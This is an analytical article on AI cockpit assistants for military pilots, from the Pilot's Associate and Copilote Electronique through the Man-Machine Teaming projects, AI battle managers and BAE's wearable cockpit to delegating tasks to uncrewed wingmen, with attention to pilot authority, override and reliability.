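A transport crew has more time than a fighter pilot to consider a proposal, and its mission follows a plan more closely. Schulte (2002), in *Cognitive Automation for Attack Aircraft*, applied the approach to work closer to a fighter pilot's with the Tactical Mission Management System, an experimental assistant for ground attack. Simulator trials with German air force pilots compared the prototype with a reference cockpit on task performance, workload, situation awareness and acceptance. This comparison made the trials a better test than CAMA's of whether the assistant itself helped.

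### Plans for fast jets in France and Britain

France's Copilote Electronique was the European project closest in purpose to today's plans, because it was for the Rafale. The French defence procurement agency started it in 1986 and aimed to have such systems in combat aircraft by about 2010. In 1994 it funded three more years of work on a version for strike and escort missions. This phase aimed only to produce a simulation on the ground, which did not have to run in real time.

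Six organisations shared the work. Dassault Aviation was responsible for the pilot interface and the model of the pilot, and four other companies covered aircraft systems, the mission, air threats and ground threats. An aerospace medical research institute wrote the rules for how the software should interact with its user. The team admitted, in its paper in Taylor and Reising's collection, that dividing the work this way could have produced "a collection of nice but incoherent functionalities". To prevent that, all the modules had to describe plans and goals in a common language, much as Lockheed's modules had to share one graph. The French team had discussed its work with Lockheed's.

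The institute's rules came partly from a study of Mirage F1 reconnaissance pilots, which found that pilots often compromise between the ideal response and the mental effort it would take. An assistant should therefore not insist on the best answer when the pilot has no time to understand it. It should also respect differences in how pilots organise their work and recognise the limits of its own competence.

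Britain ran a smaller project, the Mission Management Aid, from 1988. At its end, nine aircrew watched the software handle a scripted attack mission and then stated how much authority it should have for each task. They were happy for it to monitor fuel and timing without telling them. Nearly all resisted giving it the same freedom over the aircraft's route and electronic defences, and eight of the nine wanted it to change the route only when instructed. Two objected that its route planning ignored factors they would normally consider, such as the weather. The aircrew did not fly the mission, so their answers show what they expected to accept. Miller and Dorneich found that such expectations often changed after even a short time with a working associate.

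### Recovering from a wrong guess

These programmes inferred a pilot's intent from the mission plan, the controls and the behaviour of the aircraft, but none could do so with certainty. They mostly did not try to measure the pilot's mental state, though Britain's later Cognitive Cockpit was an early exception that added physiological measurements.

Miller and Riley proposed tracking the crew's goals as well as its plans, so that a wrong guess would do less harm. A helicopter can stop and hover, so its crew can do tasks in many different orders, and software built around a fixed sequence soon fails to identify the current task. The goals change less often. If the software correctly infers that the crew wants to leave the area, it can offer some help even if it cannot determine which way they intend to go.

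They also wanted the crew to be able to state a goal directly, as long as the system never required it. The four buttons in the Apache served this purpose. A system might also infer some of a pilot's goals from the orders the pilot gives to uncrewed wingmen. An order to jam a particular radar, for instance, is strong evidence of where the pilot means to go next.

### Authorisation before take-off

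A pilot in combat has no time to decide how to divide tasks with the software, so pilots mostly chose before the flight which actions the associate could take alone, which needed consent and which it could only suggest. Miller and Dorneich give two reasons for leaving this choice to pilots. Pilots answer for what their aircraft does, so they must have the final say over it. They were also often unwilling to use an associate they could not control or at least override.

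Those permissions were hard to write. John Zenyuh and colleagues at Search Technology, a company that worked on the Pilot's Associate, interviewed pilots and collected principles that everyone accepted. One was that the system must never seize control, but most people would want an exception if the aircraft were about to hit the ground and the pilot could not prevent it. In their paper for Taylor and Reising's collection, the engineers narrowed the principle step by step. The final version named particular controls and allowed an exception only when impact was imminent on the current flight path and recovery was beyond the pilot's physical and mental abilities.

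Even in that version, the software must judge what the pilot is capable of. Zenyuh and colleagues had found that rules about "high pilot mental workload" were unworkable for the same reason, and they preferred conditions that a computer can check. For example, the landing gear should be down on final approach. If it isn't, the system can warn the pilot without working out why.

Such rules are predictable, which pilots valued highly, but they cover only situations that someone foresaw. Miller and Dorneich warn that an override switch is a coarse safeguard in other situations. They also suggest telling the pilot about a change before it happens and providing a quick way back to the previous display.

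### The cost of hand-written knowledge

Specialists had to supply every rule, plan and template in these systems, and Miller and Riley thought this was perhaps the largest obstacle to putting an associate into service. The Pilot's Associate needed each tactic in several matching forms, such as a plan for the tactics module and a list of information needs for the pilot interface. All of these forms had to be revised for new weapons and tactics. A single standard version would also have been of limited use, because squadrons have their own procedures and pilots their own preferences.

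Pilots can't easily explain what they do by habit, so interviews did not produce everything the software needed. After its exchanges with Lockheed, the French team concluded that questionnaires and interviews could provide only a first draft, which the engineers then had to test and correct at length in a simulator.

Honeywell tried to automate part of the work. Its software analysed simulated flights in which a pilot achieved a known goal by a method missing from the Pilot's Associate. It identified why the method had succeeded, then produced a general plan and a list of the information a pilot would need to carry it out. The time to add a new tactical plan fell from about a week to about an hour. Human judges found the information lists as accurate as those written by engineers, and more complete.

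The demonstration dealt mainly with defeating missile sites, and the software could explain a pilot's success only because engineers had already given it a model of causes and effects. Building that model was slow, skilled work. Later assistants that learn from data need fewer hand-written rules but many more examples.

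## Learning-based assistants: Man-Machine Teaming and its successors

Engineers don't have to write every rule by hand if the software learns from examples. They give a model, usually a neural network, many cases, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those cases. Language models learn this way from huge amounts of text, which lets them answer questions in ordinary language. France's Man-Machine Teaming programme, which started around the beginning of 2018, paid companies and laboratories to find uses for AI in combat aircraft. By early 2026, American military pilots had tried AI assistants in flight.

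These assistants do very different jobs, so it helps to know whether each one presents information, recommends an action, or acts. Software that draws a missile battery's range on the map presents information. If it proposes a detour, it recommends an action, and if it turns the aircraft onto the detour, it acts. The pilot has less time to catch a mistake when the software acts than when it only presents information.

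### What changes when software learns

The main advantage of learning-based assistants is that they can cover more of what pilots ask and do. The Apache crews of 1998 corrected their associate with four buttons, whereas a language model can accept a question in the pilot's own words, even one that no engineer expected. A model can also learn habits that pilots can't explain in an interview, as long as the training examples contain them. But air forces have few recordings of real combat, so developers rely on simulators. A model trained in a simulator learns the simulator's errors along with the tactics.

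It is also harder to say where the coverage ends. Engineers can list the situations for which they wrote rules. A neural network produces an answer for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a model has learned to recognise three intentions: attacking, avoiding a threat and returning to base. It gives each intention a score *z*, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

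- p(attack) = e^z(attack) / (e^z(attack) + e^z(avoid) + e^z(return))
- with scores of 4, 1 and 0: p(attack) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) = 0.94

Now the pilot turns back towards the enemy to protect a damaged wingman, which never happened in the training examples. If the movements look enough like an attack to produce the same scores, the software again reports an attack with 94 per cent confidence. The three probabilities must add up to one, so the formula cannot return "none of these". Germany's CASSY would have found no match on its list of intentions and warned of a pilot error. That warning would also have been wrong, but the crew would have known that the software had not recognised their intention.

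Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but a check strict enough to catch real surprises also raises many false alarms. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) mentions monitoring algorithms for a learned missile-evasion agent that flies a modified F-16. The algorithms compared the agent's behaviour in the aircraft with its behaviour in simulation.

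Advice from learned software is also harder to explain. A rule-based assistant can list the rules that led to its advice, but a neural network has no such list. A language model can write an explanation, but the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Two partial remedies are to make the software show the document it relied on and to combine learned components with explicit rules and facts. In *Collaboration agent Humain*, Dassault engineers Dargent and Huet (2019) named this combination as a challenge for future combat aircraft, along with explainability and the approval of algorithms for use in flight.

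### How Man-Machine Teaming worked

The French defence procurement agency, the DGA, gave Dassault Aviation and Thales a 36-month contract. Jean-Michel Hermer, Thales's director of combat drone programmes, told Le Journal de l’Aviation that the DGA notified the companies on 18 December 2017. Dassault Aviation (2018) gave the date as January 2018. Some later accounts say March, when the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, presented the programme publicly.

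Man-Machine Teaming had a budget of €30 million for about 40 projects. Dassault led the work on mission management, and Thales led on sensors and how crews interact with the aircraft. The two companies held sessions with aircrew to find out what was wrong with existing equipment, then drew up research topics with the DGA. Small firms, start-ups and laboratories applied with proposals of a page or two. Dassault, Thales and the DGA chose among the proposals and could fund two rival approaches to the same problem.

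The first round of 19 projects had started by the end of 2018 and involved 16 companies, 8 start-ups and 4 laboratories, according to Dassault Aviation's *Human-machine interface*. A second round of 19 followed in November 2019. Hermer had expected each round to last 12 to 18 months, which would take the second into late 2020 or the first half of 2021. The projects covered six topics: "virtual assistant and smart cockpit", human-machine interaction, mission management, intelligent sensors, sensor services, and robotic support and maintenance.

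Hermer's examples ranged from presenting information to acting. Software might give the pilot the relevant fact from a sensor image instead of the image itself, adapt the flight path to outside conditions, or change a sensor's mode by itself when the mission entered a new phase. Even the first example takes a decision away from the pilot, because the software selects what to leave out.

The programme was unlikely to produce finished equipment. Hermer expected projects to start at level 2 or 3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in operation, and to gain one or two levels. Even a very successful project would therefore end at about 5. He did not expect tests on aircraft.

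### The assistant Dassault described

Dargent and Huet divided the future assistant's work into four roles: guardian angel, analyst, adviser and delegate. The analyst presents information, the adviser recommends and the delegate acts. The guardian angel might do any of these, depending on whether it warns the crew or intervenes.

In one example, the pilot asks how dangerous a threat is, and the assistant replies that it is a short-range weapon that reaches 5 nautical miles. The pilot then asks how high to fly to avoid it, and the assistant suggests 40,000 feet. The first answer states a fact and the second recommends an action, although to the pilot they are parts of one conversation. Recommending an altitude also requires knowing about other threats, because an aircraft at 40,000 feet may be safe from this weapon but visible to a longer-range radar that the pilot had been flying low to avoid.

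The assistant was to draw its answers from an ontology, a structured store of concepts and the relations between them. It would therefore have kept some of the older associates' hand-written knowledge but made it much easier to query.

Dassault also wanted the aircraft to monitor its crew. For each task, the software would compare the crew's expected actions and mental effort with those it measured, and estimate whether the crew could still do the task. If they couldn't, it might reconfigure the system. A wrong estimate could take work away from a pilot who was coping well.

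### Two of the funded projects

PRECOGS ("poly-recognition of cognitive states"), one of the first-round projects, worked on the measuring side of this idea. It ran from 2019 to 2021 with €140,000 in funding, according to Rauffet (2022) in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*. Two postdoctoral researchers, working in succession from February 2019 to October 2020, were to classify a person's mental state and "control mode", roughly how far the person is planning ahead or merely reacting.

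The project built on earlier work for Dassault, which had used supervised learning on physiological data. In supervised learning, researchers record signals such as heart rate while people work, label each stretch with the person's state, and train a model to predict the labels from the signals. The model can be no better than its labels, and labels for overload have to be inferred because nobody can observe it directly. PRECOGS's output was meant for other software, so PRECOGS did not itself present, recommend or act. A mistake would reach the pilot indirectly, for instance if an assistant fell silent at the wrong moment.

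A second project, MOHICAN, studied how fighter pilots work with an assistant and how to measure the result. *The machine as a partner* describes how the team first worked with three fighter pilots to break missions down into tasks, and identified 21 functions that a person or a machine could perform. They then used an existing combat simulator with a single-pilot cockpit and an assistant called JESTER. Pilots made requests by voice or through a menu, and could hand over some tactical tasks. Because the assistant was immature, people behind the scenes performed some of its functions.

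The three pilots flew five rounds of simulations, each about an hour long, combining planned ground attacks, targets that appeared in flight and air-to-air interceptions. The team made each round harder than the last by adding threats, reducing fuel and making targets harder to identify. After the first round, it added a function that reminded the pilot of the safe altitude and heading. The function only presented information. Pilots trusted it in easy conditions, but their trust fell sharply when the mission became difficult and took up much of their attention.

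That result is discouraging for an assistant meant to help most when the pilot is busiest. But it comes from only three pilots, and the team added functions to the assistant and made the missions harder at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Most of the criteria also relied on interviews and questionnaires. Because people performed some of the assistant's functions, MOHICAN is better evidence of how pilots treat an assistant than of how well machine-learning software would perform.

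### What came after

It is unclear which of the 38 projects, if any, reached the Rafale. The French air force magazine Air actualités named some hoped-for "quick wins", notably for the F4 version. They included a cockpit assistant, similar to Apple's Siri, that would advise crews, and software that would analyse images from the targeting pod in real time. These were plans, and Dassault likewise describes future Rafale versions as a goal of the programme, along with the joint fighter that France and Germany have since dropped.

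The research themes are easier to follow than the products. IRT Saint Exupéry's *PEP-hiTE* (2021) outlines a 36-month, €1.6 million project that uses pupil size, heart rate and behaviour to measure in real time how well a person and an AI work together in military aviation. MOHICAN had pursued much the same aim. ActuIA reported that Dassault also joined a project at the research institute IRT SystemX on a "bidirectional" assistant, which both learns from its operator and teaches them.

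Researchers at the aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO are trying to infer what pilots intend from new kinds of evidence. According to the school, its PHYBIC project uses electrodes to work out which instrument a pilot is concentrating on, while MINERVA uses speech recognition in emergencies. The school, which also works with Dassault, cites as an example of its field an algorithm that decides which tasks to suggest to the operator and which to automate fully. Crews of the older associates mostly made that choice before take-off.

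More recent French agreements put greater weight on uncrewed aircraft. In June 2025 Dassault and the French defence AI agency agreed to study several uses of AI in air combat (Dassault Aviation, 2025). That November Dassault and Thales formed a partnership on AI for observation, situation analysis, decision-making, planning and control in crewed and uncrewed aircraft (EDR Magazine, *Dassault Aviation and cortAIx sign a strategic partnership for a sovereign AI*, 2025). Janes reported a further deal with the French company Harmattan AI, for the combat drone and the Rafale F5, due in service from 2030. These agreements to develop software are not evidence that it works.

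Thales also leads EPIIC, a three-year European project on fighter cockpits announced in 2023. Its €75 million budget is two and a half times that of Man-Machine Teaming. Defence Industry Europe's *European Defence Fund* lists 27 participating companies and research organisations from 12 countries. They planned to evaluate an assistant that takes account of the mission commander's stress, fatigue and overload, using data partly from helmet sensors. The description does not specify whether the assistant would only advise an overloaded commander or take over some of the work.

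In civil aviation, the German aerospace centre has tested the EU-funded JARVIS assistant in three phases of flight to assess awareness, workload and decision-making, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. Among fighter projects, Helsing's Centaur has gone further in the air, since it both made recommendations and took actions in the Gripen trials. Edgewing has so far only stated its intention to provide AI support for GCAP pilots.

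### AI battle managers

Air battle managers, on the ground or in radar aircraft, watch a wider area than fighter crews can see and tell them where the enemy is and where to go. Several American companies want software to do part of this job.

In August 2025 the US Air Force and Navy tested Raft's AI system Starsage in a joint exercise with pilots flying F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s. Fox News Digital's *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* describes two of its outputs. When pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's tasking order and a simulated sensor feed, and announced that enough aircraft were airborne to meet the mission's minimum. Later, when pilots asked about threats, it described a single group of five enemy aircraft. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask for a human instead of Starsage.

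Despite the headline, both outputs present information rather than tell a pilot where to fly, although the first could influence a mission commander's decision to go ahead. Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, claims that Starsage cuts decisions from minutes to seconds and improves accuracy, but the article includes no measurements. The simulated feed also made the test easier than real operations. If the feed was clean, Starsage did not have to handle split or false tracks like those that troubled the F-35.

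Mishra says a human battle manager serves several pilots at once, while each pilot could have a separate Starsage agent. Separate agents could shorten the wait for an answer, but they could also give two pilots different descriptions of the same enemy unless they all work from the same tactical picture.

Leidos's AlphaMosaic, developed in a DARPA air combat programme and demonstrated on F-15EX, is more ambitious. Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025) reports that the US Air Force was testing it in October 2025, aiming to field it in 2027. Leidos wants it to coordinate responses, targeting and refuelling, which would mean recommending actions and perhaps sending orders. Several software agents share the work, and the analysts compare this to the Pilot's Associate, which sometimes gave conflicting advice. They assume that the new agents use neural networks, perhaps with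 some hand-written rules, but the technical details are not public. Agents that learn could still disagree if they have different objectives. The analysts call the F-15EX demonstration successful but give no measure of its effect on the crew.

### An assistant for emergencies

An assistant from Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School has a narrower job, which is to help pilots respond to warning lights. When a light comes on, a pilot normally has to search checklists and manuals for the cause and the remedy. The assistant runs on an iPad and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. The pilot can ask follow-up questions. The assistant recommends what to do, and the pilot carries out the procedure.

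Retrieval makes the model less likely to invent a procedure, but it may still retrieve the wrong one. Two different failures can trigger the same warning light, and an accurate quotation from the wrong checklist could be more convincing than an obvious invention. The assistant therefore has to diagnose the fault well, which is harder than finding text.

The team first used a full-motion simulator, where it could stage failures too dangerous to try in flight. Then 24 test pilots flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) lists workload, decision-making and the ability to diagnose confusing failures as the measures. In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results.

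This design is stronger than a demonstration because it compares each pilot's performance with and without the assistant. The comparison will be fair only if the team varied the order of the flights and which scenario was flown with the assistant, since pilots improve with practice. Test pilots are unusually good at questioning a system they do not trust, so squadron pilots might follow wrong advice more often. The researchers have since built a version that speaks and can process images. Speech would spare the pilot from looking down at a tablet, but a spoken answer is harder to check against the original checklist.

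## The wearable and virtual cockpit in Tempest and GCAP

An assistant's advice helps only if the pilot can take it in while flying and fighting. BAE Systems has proposed moving most of the cockpit into the pilot's helmet. It calls this the wearable cockpit, and "virtual cockpit" usually means the same thing. The company developed the idea for Tempest, the British-led fighter project that merged with Japan's in 2022 to become GCAP. BAE Systems (2018) described a "software-only cockpit", in which images in the helmet replace many of the physical instruments and switches. The pilot operates it by eye movement, gesture, voice and touch, and engineers rearrange it by changing the software.

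Eurofighter and F-35 pilots already see flight data and target symbols on their helmet visors, but both aircraft also have dashboard screens. The wearable cockpit would remove most or all of those screens. The pilot would still see the real sky through the visor, with images laid over it.

### How a symbol stays on its target

Some symbols, such as a speed reading, can stay in one corner of the visor wherever the pilot looks, but others have to stay fixed to something outside the helmet. In a mock-up at the 2022 Farnborough air show, enemy missile batteries appeared as red domes on the horizon, according to Defense One's *Tempest Tabula Rasa* (2022). To keep a dome over its battery, the software has to track exactly where the pilot's head is pointing.

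Cameras in the cockpit can measure the direction of the pilot's head by following markers on the helmet, often with help from motion sensors inside it. To place a symbol over a target, the software combines this direction with the aircraft's attitude and the target's position, and an error in any of them moves the symbol. If the helmet slips by 1 degree, a symbol on a target 10 kilometres away is 175 metres off. Pilots can correct a constant error before take-off by lining up a mark in the visor with a reference point in the cockpit, but this doesn't correct a false track from the fusion software.

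Delay causes a different error. The system needs time to measure the head's position, draw the image and display it, and the head keeps moving meanwhile. The angular error is the head's speed multiplied by the delay. For a head turning at 100 degrees a second, an illustrative figure:

- with a delay of 50 milliseconds, the error is 100 × 0.05 = 5 degrees
- with a delay of 20 milliseconds, it is 100 × 0.02 = 2 degrees

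At 10 kilometres, 5 degrees is about 875 metres. The symbol catches up when the head stops, but pilots in a dogfight seldom keep their heads still. A virtual instrument panel would also slide whenever the pilot looked round.

Software can reduce the error by predicting where the head will be when the image appears. If it assumes a constant speed, the remaining error comes from the head's acceleration and equals ½ × acceleration × delay². At 1,000 degrees per second squared, the remaining error is 1.25 degrees for a 50-millisecond delay and 0.2 degrees for a 20-millisecond delay. A shorter delay therefore reduces both how far the head moves before the image appears and the error in predicting that movement.

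### Eyes, hands and voice

An eye tracker typically shines infrared light on the eye and films the pupil and the reflection. The system combines this with the direction of the head to work out what the pilot is looking at. Sunlight also contains infrared, and the BAE engineer Jacob Greene told Eden in *Future cockpits* that reliable tracking in direct sunlight has been a limiting factor.

People also look at many things they don't want to select, so BAE's design has the pilot confirm each selection. The pilot looks at a virtual button to highlight it, then makes a gesture to press it. Greene suggests confirming with a real button on the stick or throttle instead. Suzy Broadbent, BAE's human factors manager, told The Engineer that pilots could choose between these methods and voice.

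BAE's Jean Page also wants software to infer the pilot's goal from their gaze and help without always asking permission, as long as the pilot can see what it is doing. Gaze alone is weak evidence of a pilot's goal, and the Apache associate, which had a similar aim, sometimes misjudged what its crew intended.

### Sound and touch

People locate sounds mainly by comparing what reaches each ear. A sound from the right is louder in the right ear and arrives there up to about 0.7 milliseconds earlier. Software can imitate these differences in a headset, so that a missile warning seems to come from the missile's direction. The system must also track the pilot's head, so that the warning moves from the side to the front as the pilot turns to face the threat.

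However, pilots under heavy pressure may not hear a warning, and spoken messages can mask more important sounds. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, tested an airliner assistant with four professional pilots in a simulator. The pilots disliked its spoken narration, mainly because of this risk of masking.

BAE therefore tried a gaming vest that vibrates at different points on the chest and back. In *The real life Lancashire Top Guns* (Barham, 2022), a television reporter describes taking part in one trial. She worked on two tasks on tablets in a light aircraft while either an alarm sounded or the vest vibrated, first in level flight and then in a 60-degree banked turn, which produces 2g, or twice normal weight. The vest vibrated in a different place each time, which gave her extra help with the task. Any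 improvement with the vest might have come from this extra information rather than the sense of touch. The trial's 2g was also far below the 9g that many fighters can reach.

BAE engineers told the trade journalist Ed Hill that pilots reacted faster to the vest than to other cues. In simulator tests at Rochester, they compared cues from a moving control stick, spatial sound and augmented-reality glasses, and found the stick most effective. They gave no figures for either result.

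Other researchers have published more detail. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* describes a simulator study of 21 flight instructors. When the automation changed what it was doing, a third of them got a visual cue, a third felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third got both. Those with only visual cues noticed 83 per cent of the changes, and the groups with vibration did better. *Full-Body Haptic Cueing for Augmented Operator Perception* (2026) covers a task closer to a mission commander's, controlling a drone swarm. Vibrating vests and sleeves helped people keep the swarm in formation without adding to their perceived workload, but gave only modest help in locating the gates on the course. Visibility mattered most for avoiding obstacles.

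Touch therefore looks useful for attracting attention and giving a rough direction, but it also has risks. Four pilots tried an earlier American vest in a Black Hawk helicopter. Slides on the website of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, list equipment failure, over-reliance and abnormal reactions by the pilot among the possible drawbacks of that technology.

### From a blank dashboard to a large screen

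The wearable cockpit concept is slightly older than Tempest. BAE Systems (2017) unveiled a demonstrator built around its Striker II helmet, which has a full-colour display. Defense News (2018) reported that the full-scale Tempest model at Farnborough in July 2018 had a blank black panel, and that visitors saw the instruments only when they put on a helmet. The 2022 mock-up contained only two joysticks and a helmet. The wearer accessed the aircraft's systems by looking at a row of circles, and empty rectangles could become drone controls or lists of threats. Britain's Royal Air Force describes the aim as a cockpit "without a single physical dial or screen".

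BAE's engineers have also described a less radical version. The design Greene describes in Eden's article pairs the helmet with a large area display (a single wide screen across the dashboard) and keeps the buttons on the stick and throttle.

The latest helmet is Project Intuity, which BAE showed at Farnborough in July 2026. *Future of fighter pilot helmet technology to be unveiled at Farnborough* (BAE Systems, 2026) describes it as a testbed rather than a single product. It has head tracking, spatial sound and twice the display area of current helmets, according to BAE Systems' *Project Intuity demonstrator*. BAE still has to develop some features further, including eye tracking, which was central to the 2018 concept. *Farnborough 2026* (Jennings, 2026) links the helmet to aircraft such as GCAP, but BAE has not said whether it belongs to a particular programme or when it might enter service,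 according to *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026).

### What has flown

BAE has reported flights with several parts of the wearable cockpit, but not with the complete system. BAE Systems (2015) announced night flights to evaluate the Striker II's digital night vision. The Eurofighter nations have since paid for more development and flight testing under a £133 million contract, according to the RAF's *European nations invest in BAE Systems' most advanced fighter pilot helmet*. The haptic vest has flown in light aircraft.

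In October 2020 the Tempest partners announced that flight tests of wearable-cockpit concepts had begun. The only flights described in Rolls-Royce's *Latest UK technology revealed for a ground-breaking combat aircraft* (2020) used a Eurofighter Typhoon to test eye trackers and other sensors that monitor the pilot's stress and fatigue. Monitoring is a less demanding use of an eye tracker than control, because one bad reading hardly changes a one-minute average but could select the wrong virtual button.

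The public demonstrations of virtual controls have been on the ground. In June 2026 a BAE test pilot used a Eurofighter simulator to show journalists how the aircraft might direct uncrewed wingmen. Jennings (2026) reported in *BAE Systems concepting Eurofighter control of CCAs for LTE* that the simulator combined a large area display with the Striker II. The demonstration is probably a better guide to GCAP than the bare mock-ups, since BAE's Tempest and Eurofighter teams have worked together on cockpit technology, according to Shephard Media's *Analysis of Tempest technologies paves way for new Eurofighter Typhoon cockpit*. But the manufacturer's own pilot was at the controls, so it shows little about how squadron pilots would cope.

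Other European work is no further along. Airbus leads research on voice, gesture and eye tracking in the EPIIC project. Airbus (2025) described the project's technologies as still at an early stage of readiness. Britain's demonstrator aircraft is due to begin flight tests in early 2028, Aerospace Testing International reports, about seven years before GCAP should enter service.

### Why remove the instruments?

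Nick Colosimo, a BAE technologist, gave the main arguments for a virtual cockpit in 2018: it weighs less, each pilot can arrange it to suit them, and engineers can update it in software when the aircraft gets a new weapon or sensor. Broadbent told Flaig in *The 'wearable cockpit' could change fighter-jet controls forever* that BAE engineers working on existing fighters were "scrabbling around almost for buttons" and display space with every addition. Software would free them from that search, though they would still have to test each new layout with pilots.

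A pilot commanding other aircraft needs even more display space. Sampson notes that US Navy F-35 pilots have controlled drones from tablets during training, which means they have to look down. A helmet could show each wingman's fuel, weapons and orders while the pilot looks outside.

More display space does not, however, give the pilot more attention. Skaff's story of the pilots engrossed in their new data-link display illustrates this. It is also hard to judge distance in a view from the pilot's seat. Two wingmen 40 and 60 kilometres ahead in the same direction would appear on top of each other on the visor, but a map would show the 20 kilometres between them. The helmet could display a virtual map, but it would cover part of the sky. Putting the map on a large screen and using the helmet for objects outside would avoid this.

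### Weight, controls and failure

A 2-kilogram helmet feels like 18 kilograms in a 9g turn, when the pilot is often twisting round to look behind. Display equipment at the front also pulls the head forward. BAE says its Project Intuity helmet is significantly lighter than existing ones because of new materials, better microelectronics and greater use of the aircraft's own sensors. It has not published design specifications, so outsiders can't check how much lighter the helmet is. A saving of 300 grams would reduce the load at 9g by 2.7 kilograms.

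At 9g, a forearm and hand that normally weigh 1.5 kilograms weigh 13.5, which makes precise gestures very difficult. Vibration disturbs gestures and gaze, and the straining and short breaths that keep pilots conscious at high g can distort their speech. BAE's designers accept that they need physical controls for such moments, and Flaig reports that the stick and throttle will keep many buttons. This is a good solution for any function that fits on those buttons. But Flaig also describes letting the pilot's gaze change what some buttons do, so a pilot who glanced at the wrong display could press the intended button and get the wrong function.

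Pilots also learn to find switches by feel. A virtual button has no edge to feel, and a layout that changes between missions is hard to memorise. The buttons on the stick and throttle solve this for the most urgent functions. For the rest, the RAF lists haptics as a way to give pilots a sense of touch in the virtual cockpit. However, the cues BAE has described testing are mostly warnings, and a vibration on the back does not help a pilot find a control by touch.

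If the helmet fails and the aircraft has no other instruments, the pilot loses most of the cockpit at once. Even a partial loss can be serious. On 17 September 2023, a US Marine F-35B pilot was approaching Charleston, South Carolina, in cloud and heavy rain when an electrical fault disrupted several displays, including the one in his helmet, FlightGlobal reported. The US Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the F-35 Mishap* (2024) records that he ejected about 40 seconds after the fault, although the standby flight display and backup radio still basically worked. The aircraft flew on without him for 11 minutes before it crashed.

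The investigators blamed pilot error because the pilot had wrongly concluded that the aircraft was out of control, and they thought he had probably become disoriented. According to the pilot-training site Code7700, the causes they listed included intermittent display failures and head movements as he switched between displays. TWZ's *Sacked Marine Pilot Whose F-35B Flew Without Him After Ejecting* reports that the pilot said his helmet failed three times in 41 seconds. ABC News' *Pilot error blamed for crash of military jet* notes that the crash recorder did not store what he saw in the helmet, so investigators could not establish exactly how much the helmet contributed.

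The crash is a strong argument for independent physical instruments, and it suggests that pilots need practice switching to them quickly. An intermittent fault may be more dangerous than a blank visor, because pilots are tempted to keep using a picture that keeps returning. BAE's newer Eurofighter cockpit has physical displays to fall back on. Shephard Media reports that its simulator has a large screen and two "High Integrity Panels", whose name suggests that they should keep working when other displays fail. If GCAP adopts a similar layout, its cockpit will be more like the F-35's than the blank panel of 2018.

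## How a pilot gives orders to an uncrewed wingman

A pilot who commands uncrewed wingmen needs a quick way to tell them what to do. In current designs, the pilot delegates a task to the wingman's software, sets limits on how the software does it, and keeps the authority to change or cancel the task.

Under delegation, a pilot who wants to know whether a valley contains a missile battery orders a search, and the drone's software works out how to fly it. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an October 2026 flight in which an F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44 high-level directives and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres. Under remote piloting, a person would instead steer the drone up the valley turn by turn. A pre-programmed drone would follow a route loaded before take-off, even if a new radar appeared beside it. A fully autonomous drone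 would choose to search the valley without an order from the pilot.

One mission can combine several of these methods. A wingman might take off with a prepared plan, receive new tasks on the way and fly a fixed route home.

### From waypoints to intent

An order can leave more or less for the software to work out:

- A waypoint order gives a position, height and speed. Searching a valley takes a whole string of them.
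- A manoeuvre order names a movement, such as circling over a point.
- A task order names an action and a target, such as "search this area". The software chooses the path and points the sensors.
- A play is a named pattern of tasks, often for several aircraft, with settings that the pilot can adjust.
- An intent order gives the result the pilot wants and the limits. For example, no missile battery may threaten the strike aircraft before 10:40, and no wingman may cross the river. The software chooses the tasks.

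Orders near the end of the list save the pilot time but give the software more room to do something the pilot did not expect.

Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) borrowed the idea of plays from sport in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*. A team can act on the name of a play because every player has learned what it involves. In the software version, each play is a hierarchy of tasks that the commander and the machines share. "Search area" might break down into flying there, sweeping the ground, photographing anything suspicious and reporting. A commander in a hurry can call the play and let the software fill in the details. With more time, the commander can open the hierarchy and set the route or choose the sensor. Like the rules in the older associates, plays cover only what someone anticipated.

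*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments with a simple playbook. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, waypoints or both. They did better with both, though their workload was slightly higher. This supports keeping lower-level orders such as waypoints available, although the participants were not also flying an aircraft.

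### Task-based guidance

Axel Schulte's group at the armed forces university in Munich, where Onken developed CASSY, has built a complete method called task-based guidance around task orders. In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte define a task by its action, target, success criteria and constraints. The target can be a point, a moving point, a line or an area. The pilot must always specify the action and the target. The software can often infer the success criteria, and constraints such as a deadline or a camera angle are optional.

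The group had earlier tried having the pilot give orders only to the team as a whole. *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs Using On-Board Cognitive Agents for Coordination* (Gangl, Lettl and Schulte, 2013) described a simulated fighter with up to three drones that divided the work among themselves. Each drone could explain its actions in synthetic speech, unprompted or when the pilot asked. In the first trials, pilots completed every mission without losing a drone. But the group later concluded that so much autonomy had weakened pilots' situation awareness and control, and had made them complacent.

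In *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021) let the pilot choose how much of each order to leave to the planner, a program on the fighter. The planner accepts orders at four levels. The pilot can give a task to the team and let the planner choose the aircraft, or can name the aircraft. The pilot can also choose the task's place in that aircraft's list, or fix the task's start time. The planner then adjusts the rest of the plan.

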